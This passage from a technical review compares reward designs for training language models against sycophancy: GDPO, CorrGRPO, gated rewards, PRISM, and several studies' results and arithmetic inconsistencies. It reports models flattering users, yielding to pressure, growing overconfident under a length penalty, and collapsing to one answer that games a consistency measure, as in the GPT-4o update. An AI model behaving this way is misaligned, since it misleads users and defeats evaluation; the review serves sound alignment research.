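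Separate normalisation also breaks the tie in the first table. Before the batch step, the four completions get +2.32, +0.16, −0.02 and −2.45, so the cautious rejection scores slightly higher than the remark on gift cards.

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on three kinds of task. The first was tool calling, where a model must choose a function and fill in its arguments. One reward, from −3 to 3, measured whether the call was correct, and another, 0 or 1, checked its format. Averaged over five runs, GDPO raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 1.5B from GRPO's 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. For the 3B model, accuracy rose from 39.2% to 40.9% and correct formatting from 81.6% to 82.2%. Liu and colleagues also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, a change that had helped with a single noisy reward in the experiments by Li, Zhang and colleagues. In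 this test, the 1.5B model never learned the format and scored 0% for formatting.

The mathematics experiments rewarded models for answering correctly and for staying within 4,000 tokens. Across three models and five tests, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in ten of the 15 comparisons, less accurate in four and equal in one. Its largest gain was 6.3 points, and none of its losses exceeded one point. It also exceeded the length limit less often in all 15 comparisons.

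In programming, GDPO passed more test cases than GRPO on all four benchmarks when there were two rewards. When the researchers added a third reward for code that ran without errors, GDPO's pass rate was higher on one benchmark, equal on another and slightly lower on two. It still produced fewer overlong answers and fewer bugs on all four. Liu and colleagues say GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO, but with three rewards that was true of answer length and bugs, not of the pass rate.

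Other researchers have found that GDPO gives anything from no benefit to a very large one. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, and Hu and colleagues each used GDPO as a baseline for their own method. Ye, Saveris and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-VL 3B to write image captions, then tested what happened without it.

| Study and measure | Components added first | Normalised separately |
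|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues: programming, 3B model | 43.3% | 43.4% |
| Hu and colleagues: programming, 7B model | 47.3% | 48.9% |
| Liang and colleagues: correct format in tool calls | 64.4% | 93.8% |
| Liang and colleagues: helpfulness and safety score | 3.26 | 3.20 |
| Ye, Saveris and colleagues: caption accuracy and coverage | 38.0 | 52.0 |

The last two rows matter most here because their rewards were continuous scores, like the probabilities from an NLI classifier. In one case, separate normalisation did not help. In the other, adding the components before normalising left the model scoring below the 43.3 it had before training. Nobody has run this comparison with a sycophancy reward, and these results don't predict how it would turn out.

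### Why it might help

Liu and colleagues attribute GDPO's better performance to the distinctions it preserves between combinations of rewards. For example, suppose two completions are each scored 0 or 1 on two rewards, and the first scores 0 on both. GRPO gives the second completion the same advantage whether it scores 1 on one reward or on both, while GDPO gives it twice as large an advantage if it scores 1 on both.

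One of their examples doesn't work. Three completions earn r₁ = (1, 1, 0) and r₂ = (0, 0, 1), so each has a total of 1 and GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero. Liu and colleagues say GDPO would give non-zero advantages. Normalising the first reward gives (0.71, 0.71, −1.41) and normalising the second gives (−0.71, −0.71, 1.41), which at equal weights add up to zero for every completion. Unequal weights would give non-zero advantages under GDPO, but also under GRPO.

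Hu and colleagues' results also count against this explanation. Their method, CorrGRPO, adds the components first, as GRPO does, but then divides by the square root of the sum of all the correlations between components, including each component's correlation of 1 with itself, instead of by the standard deviation of the total. Because it divides every score in a group by the same number, CorrGRPO has exactly the same ties as GRPO and changes only how much one group counts compared with another. Yet at all four model sizes, its average pass rate in programming was higher than GDPO's and 0.8 to 4.2 points higher than GRPO's. At least in that experiment, the size of each group's update seems to have mattered more than the number of distinct advantages.

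CorrGRPO should also reduce the problem of near ties, because it doesn't divide by a number that shrinks with the differences between rewards. But it has a weakness when components oppose each other. If two components have a correlation of −1, the correlations add up to zero, and only a tiny added constant prevents division by zero. Any remaining difference in the total then produces a very large advantage.

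### When equal influence is a mistake

Normalising each component separately assumes that each one should influence the total score according to its weight, however little it varies. That assumption is wrong when a component is flawed or its variation is noise.

The agreement penalty in the C cells has this flaw because it discourages agreement even when the evidence supports it. Suppose the reward is e − u, and u is always a fifth of e because the detector picks up little of the agreement. The total is then 0.8e, and GRPO trains the model to follow the evidence. Normalising e and u separately makes them identical, so the reward is always zero and the detector's low sensitivity no longer limits the damage from the penalty.

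Noise causes a related problem. Wang and colleagues prove that when GRPO divides by a group's standard deviation, the minimum random error in the update is inversely proportional to the reward's variance, other things being equal. If the standard deviation is 10 times smaller, this minimum is therefore 100 times larger. Their result concerns a single reward, but GDPO divides each component in the same way. The next table again uses R = e − c − 0.5h, this time for a group in which no completion agrees with the laureate. The last column gives the values before GDPO's batch step.

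| Completion | e | c | h | Advantage under GRPO | Under GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects basic income plainly (two completions) | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0 | +1.00 | +1.98 |
| Rejects it but calls the evidence limited | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1 | −1.00 | −2.57 |
| Only remarks on gift cards | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | −1.00 | −1.38 |

GDPO now ranks the remark on gift cards well above the cautious rejection. None of the four completions contradicts the baseline, so the differences in c probably mean nothing. But the standard deviation of c in this group is only 0.03, and dividing by it turns a difference of 0.05 into 1.53. That slightly outweighs the difference of 0.55 in e, which becomes 1.49. Dividing each component by its standard deviation over the whole batch would avoid this, because other groups would contain completions with a high c, which would make the standard deviation larger.

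Duplicate components also still count twice. If two of three components are identical and the third is unrelated to them, Ichihara and colleagues' formula gives each duplicate a correlation of 0.89 with the advantage and the third component a correlation of 0.45. With one duplicate removed, both remaining components would have a correlation of 0.71. This is another reason to merge R_q into R_c.

How much a component varies doesn't reliably indicate how informative it is. In another of Ichihara and colleagues' experiments, a program chose repeatedly among 50 options and received three rewards, with random noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all. Separate normalisation helped because most of the variation in the most variable reward was noise. But in a group where no completion contradicts the baseline, the least variable component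 is mostly noise.

### When a lower weight changes little

Halving a component's weight may have little effect on the trained model. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics, keeping the weight on correct answers at 1 and lowering the weight on length. At length weights of 0.75 and 0.5, the share of overlong answers on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, moved by at most 0.4 points under GRPO and 1.3 under GDPO. The share rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25. They attribute this to the length limit being much easier to satisfy than the mathematics. When they trained a smaller model, it reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its accuracy at first fell.

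GRPO's normalisation is probably also part of the reason, because it cancels the weight on length when all the answers in a group are wrong and only length distinguishes them.

Their remedy was to make the easy reward conditional on the hard one, so that a short answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct. The results on AIME were:

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
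|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the last model was more accurate than the original. On the other four tests, the conditional reward left GRPO's accuracy the same or lowered it by about a point. But it made the effect of the weights more predictable, as lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased the share of overlong answers under both methods.

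A conditional component, or gate, suits the hedging problem. Subtracting 0.5h has the same effect as adding a bonus of 0.5 for not hedging, because the two rewards differ only by a constant. The bonus could require an e of at least, say, 0.3. The cautious rejection would then score 0.5 and the remark on gift cards would stay at 0. The weakness is the threshold, because a plain rejection that adds a new argument might have an e of 0.15 and lose the bonus. Testing whether the answer states the baseline's position would make a better gate.

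Mohsin and colleagues already use one gate, a multiplier that zeroes the whole reward for any completion under 60 words. Ye, Saveris and colleagues gate only the reward for good writing, which counts only if a caption is between half and twice as long as a reference caption. Without the lower limit, the model's captions were about 80 tokens long instead of 203, and their score for accuracy and coverage was 39.4 instead of 52.0. Using both limits also worked better overall than a penalty that grew with the distance from the accepted range.

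### Products, minimums and constraints

Multiplying the components or taking the lowest one prevents a strength from fully offsetting a weakness. The table applies four rules to the original group of completions. The product rule gives e(1 − c)(1 − 0.5h), and the minimum rule takes the lowest of e, 1 − c and 1 − 0.5h.

| Completion | Weighted sum | Gated bonus | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
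| Rejects basic income, citing the figures | 0.88 | 1.38 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Rejects it but calls the evidence limited | 0 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Only remarks on gift cards | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Agrees with the laureate | −0.96 | −0.96 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The other three rules rank the cautious rejection above the remark on gift cards. But the product and the minimum score the remark almost as low as giving in to the laureate, so they provide little reason to prefer silence to giving in. With the full penalty, 1 − h, the product would also give every hedged answer zero, even if the answer was sound.

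With these measurements, taking the minimum also removes R_p from the reward. Since e can't exceed 1 − c, the value of 1 − c never changes the minimum.

Liang and colleagues compared multiplying rewards with adding them on science questions and tool calls, and neither method was reliably better. On science questions, multiplying raised the overall score of DeepSeek-R1-1.5B from 41.4 to 44.4 but lowered that of Qwen2.5 1.5B from 63.2 to 54.3. In tool calling, it raised correct formatting from 64.4% to 88.2% and one of two accuracy measures from 27.8% to 33.7%, while the other barely changed.

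A constraint sets a limit on a component instead of giving it a fixed weight. A trainer could maximise e − c while requiring that no more than 10% of answers hedge. The usual method subtracts λ(h − 0.1) and adjusts λ during training, raising it when the model hedges too often and lowering it towards zero when the model is within the limit. This is appealing for sycophancy because it leaves some room for justified hedging. But the limit applies to the average, so the model could hedge on the wrong questions and still meet it. The reward at each step is also still a weighted sum, so a good score on one component can offset a bad score on another. Liang and colleagues describe constrained methods as often unstable and hard to optimise, although they didn't include one in their experiments. One reason may be that λ responds only after the model's behaviour has changed, so it can overshoot.

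Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia also derived their penalty from a constraint, but their idealised setting let them calculate λ directly instead of adjusting it during training.

### Training a policy for each component

Liang and colleagues' own method, PRISM, trains a separate policy for each reward and combines the policies when the model writes. All of them share one language model, and a short learned prefix selects which policy is active. An additional negative policy learns the kinds of answer that fail on any of the rewards. For each possible next token, PRISM then computes

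z = α₁z₁ + … + α_N z_N − γz₋

where z₁ to z_N are the scores that the N separate policies give the token before conversion to probabilities, z₋ is the negative policy's score, and the α's and γ are weights. The combined policy writes the answers during training as well as afterwards.

For sycophancy, one policy could learn to follow the baseline, another to avoid contradicting it and a third to avoid hedging. After training, the trainer could change how much weight each policy gets. Liang and colleagues tested this with rewards for correct calls, format and length. Giving one policy a weight of 0.55 and the other two 0.25 each produced the best result on the favoured measure every time.

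PRISM also raised DeepSeek-R1-1.5B's overall score on science questions to 62.7, compared with 45.0 for the best alternative, mostly because the model followed the required format far more often. The reported lead for Qwen2.5 1.5B, 71.3 against 63.3, appears to contain an arithmetic error. The three scores behind one of its two averages have a mean of 47.6, but the paper gives 58.45. Correcting this reduces the overall score to about 65.9 and the lead from 8.0 points to 2.6. The lead for the 3B model was 0.6 points. In tool calling, PRISM beat GDPO by 1.4 points on format and 1.3 on one measure of accuracy, but trailed by 0.2 on the other.

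The method's name suggests a complete break with adding rewards, but its derivation starts from a weighted sum. In theory, the combined policy is the one that would result from training on

α₁R₁ + … + α_N R_N − γψ

with a KL penalty, where ψ is large whenever any single reward is low. Two answers with the same weighted sum would therefore still tie, apart from the effect of ψ. The practical gain comes from keeping the components from competing within the same update. The cost is that the model has to evaluate every policy for every token. With four components, memory and computation would be about five times those of an ordinary model, although running the policies in parallel limits the delay.

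### When a penalty creates another fault

All these rules concern the components that the trainer has included. A penalty can also change behaviour that none of them measures. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO and an ordinary reward model, then repeated the training with a penalty on length. They ran each version four times. At the highest penalty, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, as intended, but the model also became overconfident:

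| Measure | No penalty | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

In the second row, 1 would mean the model was always more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, and 0.5 would be no better than chance. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who tested only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have judged the penalty a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the damage.

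Lamparth and colleagues say that training pressure shifted from length to confidence, because expressing doubt takes words and reward models tend to favour confident answers. Shorter answers may instead have left less room for expressing doubt and working out the answer. In either case, a trainer would have to watch for overconfidence.

This concern applies especially to the hedging part of R_g, which directly penalises expressions of doubt. Mohsin and colleagues measure how often their models hedge but not how confident the models sound or whether that confidence is justified.

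The length penalty did not significantly change how often the model gave in to users. Such a penalty could favour sycophantic answers, because they are sometimes shorter. In 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, answers that took the person's side were on average 124.5 characters shorter, after adjusting for the model and the question. When the models gave only a verdict and wrote their open-ended answers separately, the verdict had no reliable association with length.

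Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that creates another bias or overcorrects, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer. The outcome also depends on which answers the trained model tends to write, and a fixed set doesn't contain that information. They recommend testing answers the model writes after training, with at least two different starting models, and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy together. Of 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference training, none were reported in enough detail to rule out a shift to another bias. Twelve had better results on the trained model's own answers, but were not checked for the full set of other biases.

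### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. ChatGPT flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on many reward signals, and that the relative weights of these signals shape the model's behavior. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

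Under Ichihara and colleagues' formula, an added signal could do this even if nobody lowered the weight on the first one. When a reward has only one component, that component's correlation with the advantage is 1. Adding an unrelated component with the same standard deviation reduces this to 0.71. If the two components have a correlation of −0.5, because users tend to like some of the answers that the first one penalises, the first component's correlation with the advantage falls to 0.5. OpenAI hasn't published its training method or weights, so this is only an illustration.

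OpenAI's account is also preliminary. OpenAI says user feedback probably amplified the shift, but it reports no experiment that removed the new signal and kept the other changes. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI ran before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the users' reactions, which came from the same kind of feedback as the new reward signal.

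## What the training experiments found

Mohsin and colleagues tested seven open models before and after training with their decomposed reward. They used 119 held-out groups of questions and passages with six cells per group, for a total of 714 pressured answers per model. They report the four scores from the ablations (pressure, fidelity, separation and agreement) and stance consistency, the share of answers with c below 0.35.

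### Results on held-out questions

The next table gives two of the scores before and after training. Lower is better for pressure, and higher is better for stance consistency. "Factual" covers mathematics and physics, and "opinion" covers the other two subjects.

| Model | Pressure, factual | Pressure, opinion | Stance consistency, factual | Stance consistency, opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | 0.019, 0.012 | 0.053, 0.031 | 98.1%, 98.8% | 94.7%, 96.9% |
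| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.014, 0.010 | 0.040, 0.025 | 98.6%, 99.0% | 96.0%, 97.5% |
| Gemma 2 | 0.037, 0.024 | 0.063, 0.039 | 96.3%, 97.6% | 93.7%, 96.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.049, 0.032 | 0.081, 0.049 | 95.1%, 96.8% | 91.9%, 95.1% |
| Qwen3 | 0.016, 0.015 | 0.035, 0.022 | 98.4%, 98.5% | 96.5%, 97.8% |
| Llama 3 | 0.112, 0.071 | 0.065, 0.041 | 88.8%, 92.9% | 93.5%, 95.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.030, 0.031 | 0.068, 0.031 | 97.1%, 96.9% | 93.2%, 96.9% |

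Nearly every measure improved. Fidelity and separation rose for every model on both kinds of question. The agreement score on opinion questions fell from a range of 0.07–0.21 to 0–0.09. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, had the highest agreement score before training, although it resisted pressure better than most models.

Average stance consistency rose from 96.1% to 97.2% on factual questions and from 94.2% to 96.6% on opinion questions. The gains are small because, by this measure, the untrained models seldom reversed their positions. Training reduced reversals by about 29% on factual questions and 41% on opinion questions. The basic-income example, in which the untrained model gives in at every level of pressure, is therefore unusual, unless the classifier misses many such failures. It may miss some, because answers it rates as neutral count as consistent.

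Training helped Llama 3.1 most where the pressure was strongest. On opinion questions, stance consistency rose from 94.4% to 97.8% at the lowest level of pressure and from 88.7% to 95.2% at the highest. After training, consistency was 97.3% when the passage supported the user and 95.8% when it opposed the user. This is some evidence that the model did not over-correct by simply learning to oppose users, since it would then do badly when the passage supports them.

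The pressure score is less trustworthy because it compares two pressured answers with each other. A model that gives in equally to the student and the laureate scores close to zero. The untrained model did this in the basic-income example, endorsing the policy at both levels when the passage opposed it. Mohsin and colleagues write that the score captures this failure, but two answers in favour of basic income do not contradict each other. Their own check with constructed answers confirms the weakness. When every answer asserted the user's claim, the pressure score was only 0.075, about half of what Llama 3.1 scored after the supervised warm-up.

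### Errors and conflicts in the reported scores

The main text and an appendix give opposite definitions of fidelity. In the appendix, a high value means that the model gives the same answer whatever it has read. The two also define separation differently. In the main text, it is the average probability that the answers under C and C' contradict each other. In the appendix, it is the correlation between the appendix's version of fidelity and the level of pressure, so a high value means that the model ignores its passage more as the pressure grows. If the main results use the appendix's definitions, the reported gains in fidelity and separation mean that the model got worse on both measures.

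Some of the numbers fit only the formulas in the appendix. After the warm-up, separation was −0.78 for Llama 3.1 and −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1, which is possible for a correlation but not for an average of probabilities. The check with constructed answers also favors the appendix, because separation was 0.0000 when the researchers used the baselines as answers, even though the filter had selected baselines that contradict each other. The ablations fit the main text better. Removing R_c halved fidelity, as expected if fidelity measures entailment by the baseline. The researchers may have used different formulas at different stages. Until they clarify which they used, stance consistency is the safest guide to what training achieved.

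The results for Llama 3.1 have further problems. Its pressure score on factual questions got slightly worse, from 0.0297 to 0.0312. After training, its four main scores on factual questions match those on opinion questions to four decimal places. Two different sets of questions would almost never produce this, so one row is probably a copy of the other, or both are averages over all the questions. Its fidelity score also doubled on factual questions, while no other model's rose by more than 36%. Any error in these four scores would also affect the ablations, which all used Llama 3.1 and are compared against them.

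The stance-consistency figures for this model are also inconsistent with one another. Each level of pressure has the same number of answers, so the average over the three levels should equal the overall figure. On factual questions, the three levels average 96.8% before training and 97.9% after, a gain of 1.1 points, but the overall figures show a loss of 0.2 points. The discrepancies are small, but the effects are small too.

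### Kinds of pressure absent from training

The most impressive results come from SycophancyEval, a benchmark that Sharma and colleagues introduced. Mohsin and colleagues used three of its tests, with 200 items each. In the first, the user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question. In the second, the user asks "Are you sure?" after the model answers. The third measures how much more positive the model's feedback becomes when users present a text as their own. The table gives the rate of sycophancy before and after training.

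| Model | Wrong answer suggested | "Are you sure?" | Feedback gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5%, 55.0% | 0%, 0% | 0.5, −1.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.1%, 61.2% | 4.7%, 1.2% | 9.3, 3.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.3%, 64.1% | 6.2%, 1.9% | 11.4, 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.4%, 53.1% | 1.8%, 0.7% | 4.8, 1.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74.8%, 58.9% | 3.1%, 0.9% | 7.1, 2.8 |

When users suggested a wrong answer, sycophancy fell by about 16 to 17 points in every model, although the training questions never took this form. This is good evidence that the models learned more than to ignore three fixed phrases about students, economists and laureates. But 53% to 64% of the answers were still sycophantic. One likely reason is that the training passages always supplied the answer, whereas here the models had to rely on their own knowledge. The models might also have made some of these errors anyway, but Mohsin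 and colleagues don't report how often they chose the wrong answer without a suggestion.

Each rate in the first column is a share of 200 answers, so it should be a multiple of 0.5%, but only the two Llama 3.1 rates are. Discarded answers would explain this, though the researchers don't mention discarding any.

The second column may reflect the test more than the models. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist and Update*, used multiple-choice questions from the same part of SycophancyEval and pushed back insistently without giving evidence. Llama 3.1 8B gave in 90% of the time and Mistral 7B 82%, where Mohsin and colleagues found 0% and 6.2%. Differences in wording and scoring must account for most of this gap. When untrained models almost never fail a test, training has little room to improve their results.

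In the third column, Llama 3.1 went from a negligible bias towards users' own work to a slightly larger bias against it. Mohsin and colleagues count this as an improvement because they treat every lower number as better, including negative ones.

They also wrote 200 prompts that work the pressure into a story, such as a professor's opinion or a consensus among colleagues, and tested Llama 3.1 on them. Average stance consistency rose from 95.4% to 97.4% on factual questions and from 92.1% to 94.2% on opinion questions. It fell only on opinion questions in which the user had invested effort or feeling in a view, from 93.4% to 93.1%. The pressure score there rose by 0.0008, which the paper reports as 0.001 in one place and 0.008 in another. These changes are not real evidence that training failed for emotional pressure. The set has only 100 opinion prompts, divided among three kinds of pressure,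 so 0.3 points is less than one answer. The two-point average gains are also too small to rely on with so few prompts.

In their conclusion, Mohsin and colleagues add that the models improved by 11 to 18 points on two parts of ELEPHANT, a benchmark of open-ended advice. The models did not improve on two other parts, which require challenging the user's premises or moral position. The paper has no table or description of this test, so these figures are weak evidence.

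### The missing single-score comparison

All of these results compare a model before and after training. The training included new data, a supervised warm-up and a length rule as well as the decomposed reward. Any of these could have helped, and so might any reward for following the passage. Mohsin and colleagues didn't run the same pipeline with a single-score reward, so their experiments don't test whether decomposition itself is useful.

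Two such runs would be informative. One would use an ordinary reward model to test their claim that preference scores leave sycophancy in place. In the other, a judge would give 1 to any completion that takes the baseline's position and 0 to any other. If the second run did as well as the full reward, the separate components would be useful mainly for diagnosis.

The ablations don't show whether a simpler reward would have worked as well, because every run kept at least four of the five reward components. The comparison of training stages doesn't show this either. On opinion questions, Llama 3.1's stance consistency fell to about 80% after the warm-up and recovered to about 96% after GRPO. GRPO clearly worked, but a simpler reward might have produced the same recovery.

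### Paying for surprisingly common answers

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, did include a single-score run. Their reward comes from the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method for getting honest answers from people when nobody can check them. The model answers a true-or-false question 64 times, and each time it also predicts what percentage of people would say "true". The reward adds two terms:

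- The information score is ln(x/y), where x is the share of the group that gave the same answer and y is the share that the group predicted, as a geometric mean. It pays for answers that are more common than expected.
- The prediction score is higher the closer a completion's prediction comes to the group's actual split.

Neither term uses the correct answer. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that a completion that echoes the user receives a lower reward on average than an honest one if the group is very large, the predictions are accurate and some further assumptions hold.

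The proof depends on those accurate predictions. Suppose 70% of completions echo a user who says "true", while the group predicts only 50%. Echoing the user then earns ln(0.7/0.5), or +0.34, and resisting earns ln(0.3/0.5), or −0.51, so the information score rewards sycophancy. Only the prediction score stops this from lasting, by pulling the predictions towards 70%.

The ablation supports this. Mytsyk and colleagues trained SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, with different combinations of reward terms and counted how often adding the user's opinion changed the model's answer. Before training, it changed the answer on 23% of the questions.

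| Reward | Change in sycophancy (points) | Change in accuracy under pressure (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Information and prediction | −19.0 | +13 |
| Information only | +24.5 | −29 |
| Prediction only | −13.6 | +11 |
| Correct answer only | −18.0 | +17 |

Training on the information score alone roughly doubled sycophancy. When the researchers tested this model with its training prompt, which asks for a prediction as well as an answer, it gave the same answer to everything. Sycophancy appeared to fall by 24 points because the model's answer never changed. Any measure that counts only changes of answer cannot distinguish this kind of collapse from a real reduction in sycophancy.

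It is puzzling that the prediction score worked on its own, since it doesn't depend on which answer a completion gives. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest the prompt's statement that surprisingly common answers score higher may have helped, but they did not test this.

The last row matters most to the case for decomposition. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one did about as well as the two-term reward, so splitting the reward gave no clear improvement over a single score for correctness. With 100 test questions and one run per reward, a one-point difference is a single question. The two-term reward does have the advantage of needing no answer key.

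The method was also unreliable across models. Under the ordinary prompt, sycophancy rose by one to three points in Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B. It fell by nine points in Phi-3, but only after the researchers picked a checkpoint by hand. Their automatic rule had chosen a collapsed one. All five models held out longer in a test with repeated pushback, three of them by a statistically significant margin. On SmolLM3, ordinary fine-tuning on labelled examples reduced sycophancy to 1%, compared with 4% for the two-term reward, and used about one eightieth of the computation.

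### Putting a price on agreement

Ranaldi and Pucci (2026), in *Learning Multilingual Agentic Policy to Control Sycophancy*, have the model choose an action before it replies. It can ask for clarification, go along with the user or counter the user's claim. The reward for a conversation is

R = η · accuracy − α · (clarifying questions) − β · (counters) − γ · (agreement with the user's claim)

The β term applies only when the user has not hinted at an answer, and the γ term only when the hint is misleading. The model is therefore not penalized for contradicting a user who is wrong. This resembles a penalty for conflicts only, and it avoids the flaw in R_g, which penalizes the model for agreeing with users who are right.

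Ranaldi and Pucci train the model with many combinations of the four weights, stating the weights in the prompt, and then train a second policy to choose suitable weights for each question. Instead of using GRPO, they sample 64 conversations, find the sequence of actions with the highest average reward, and fine-tune the model on the best conversation with that sequence. The table shows how often three models adopted the user's misleading hint before and after training.

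| Model | Multiple choice | Arithmetic | Questions with no agreed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44%, 12% | 56%, 14% | 89%, 29% |
| Qwen3 8B | 41%, 8% | 47%, 9% | 86%, 32% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 50%, 9% | 55%, 11% | 80%, 25% |

These large reductions conflict with another of the paper's results. Ranaldi and Pucci also report the share of initially sycophantic answers that training corrected, which averages 29.8% for Gemma. But Gemma's rate on multiple choice falls from 50% to 9%, so at least 41 of every 50 sycophantic answers, or 82%, must have disappeared. The same calculation gives at least 69% on each of their six tests. If both sets of figures cover the same questions, one of them must be wrong.

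These experiments also lack a single-score control. The main trained alternative was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Its pairs contrasted sound proofs with flawed ones, so its training included no examples of a user applying pressure. DPO still corrected 24.7% of Gemma's sycophantic answers by the second measure, not far below the full method.

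The weights seem to give some control over the model. On questions with false premises, Llama 3 countered the user first in 18% of cases when α and γ were both low, and in 84% when both were high. A single preference score can't be adjusted this way after training. But the model's behavior doesn't change smoothly with the weights. It asked for clarification 72% of the time with both weights low, but only 6% of the time with both at exactly zero, when clarification carries no penalty.

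The training data also include no users who give a correct hint. Users give either no hint or a misleading one, so the model could earn the maximum reward by opposing every hint, and the main results would not reveal this.

### Rewarding each step of reasoning

Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, tested that missing case. Their method, SMART, gives a final reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and adds a progress reward for each step of the model's reasoning:

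progress at step t = H(t − 1) − H(t)

H(t) is the model's remaining uncertainty about the answer after step t, measured as entropy. Without further scaling, these rewards add up to H(0) − H(T), where T is the last step, because the intermediate terms cancel. The individual steps still matter because training credits each one with the rewards from that point on.

As written, the progress formula measures how much more certain the model becomes, whether or not it is becoming certain of the correct answer. Moving from 50–50 to 90–10 earns 0.37 even if the 90% is on the user's mistake, and only the final reward distinguishes this from a move towards the correct answer. Beigi and colleagues describe progress as movement towards the correct answer, so their code may use the answer key in a way the formula doesn't show.

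They tested three models on SycophancyEval. The first three columns show accuracy after the user challenges a correct answer. The last three show how often the models accepted a correct suggestion on questions they had got wrong.

| Training | Llama 2: challenged | Mistral: challenged | Qwen2.5: challenged | Llama 2: accepts | Mistral: accepts | Qwen2.5: accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 18.3% | 13.2% | – | – | – |
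| None, but told to reason step by step | 8.1% | 11.9% | 14.8% | 75.2% | 60.9% | 73.3% |
| GRPO, final reward only | 36.6% | 30.8% | 45.2% | 47.8% | 35.9% | 50.2% |
| SMART | 51.6% | 50.2% | 59.6% | 72.1% | 64.8% | 79.6% |

SMART beat GRPO both at resisting users who were wrong and at accepting suggestions from users who were right, which a model that had only learned to disagree more often could not do. Models trained with SMART accepted correct suggestions about as often as untrained models told to reason step by step, whereas GRPO made all three models less likely to accept them. This is the best result in favour of a multi-term reward in any of these studies. But SMART also trains on reasoning selected by a tree search, which may account for most of the improvement. A run with the same search and only the final reward would separate the effect of the search from that of the multi-term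 reward.

When Mytsyk and colleagues rebuilt SMART for SmolLM3, sycophancy under the ordinary prompt fell only from 23% to 17%, which was not a statistically significant change. They acknowledge that their version differs from the original, so this is only weak evidence that SMART's results fail to replicate.

### Resisting pressure and updating on evidence

Yang and Yeung criticise reward decomposition directly in *Resist and Update*. They argue that a model's resistance to pressure is uninformative unless one also measures whether the model still updates on evidence, since a model that never changes its answer resists perfectly.

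To measure both, they built puzzles in which the correct belief follows from Bayes' rule. The model sees clues about a hidden fact with two possible values, each clue with a stated reliability, and then the user disagrees. If the user is right 80% of the time, the disagreement is evidence and should shift the odds by a factor of four. If the user is right half the time, the odds should not change. The user's words can be the same in both cases. Before any training, Qwen2.5 7B gave in 77% of the time to plain pressure and 54% of the time to a user whose stated reliability was 50%.

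Yang and Yeung then fine-tuned the model only to resist. On phrasings absent from training, it resisted 100% of the time and updated on evidence 1% of the time. They describe decomposed rewards as the same kind of training with both goals stated explicitly. They say such training is costly and makes the model lose responsiveness to evidence when resistance is the only goal.

The best reply is that nobody proposes a decomposed reward with resistance as its only goal. R_c and R_pos exist to prevent this failure, and even R_p switches its baseline with the passage. Yang and Yeung concede that fine-tuning on both goals can match their method on familiar kinds of question, though the model showed signs of having memorised templates. They did not train a model with Mohsin and colleagues' reward, but their result is a strong reason not to use R_p with a single fixed baseline.

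This reply answers only part of the criticism. Mohsin and colleagues measured only resistance on SycophancyEval, so we don't know whether their models would still accept a good correction there. This is worth checking because Ma and colleagues found losses after training against pressure.

Yang and Yeung's alternative needs no training. They run the model a second time on the prompt without the pressure, and copy its internal state at a few late layers into the pressured run. This gave 100% on both resisting and updating. Copying the state that leads to the unpressured answer should reproduce that answer, so the result is less surprising than it sounds. The method also requires someone to remove the pressure from the prompt first, and anyone who can do that could use the cleaned prompt instead. Yang and Yeung therefore call the result an upper bound. A trained version that needs only one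 run resisted 73% of the time and updated 97% of the time.

### When the reward ignores who is speaking

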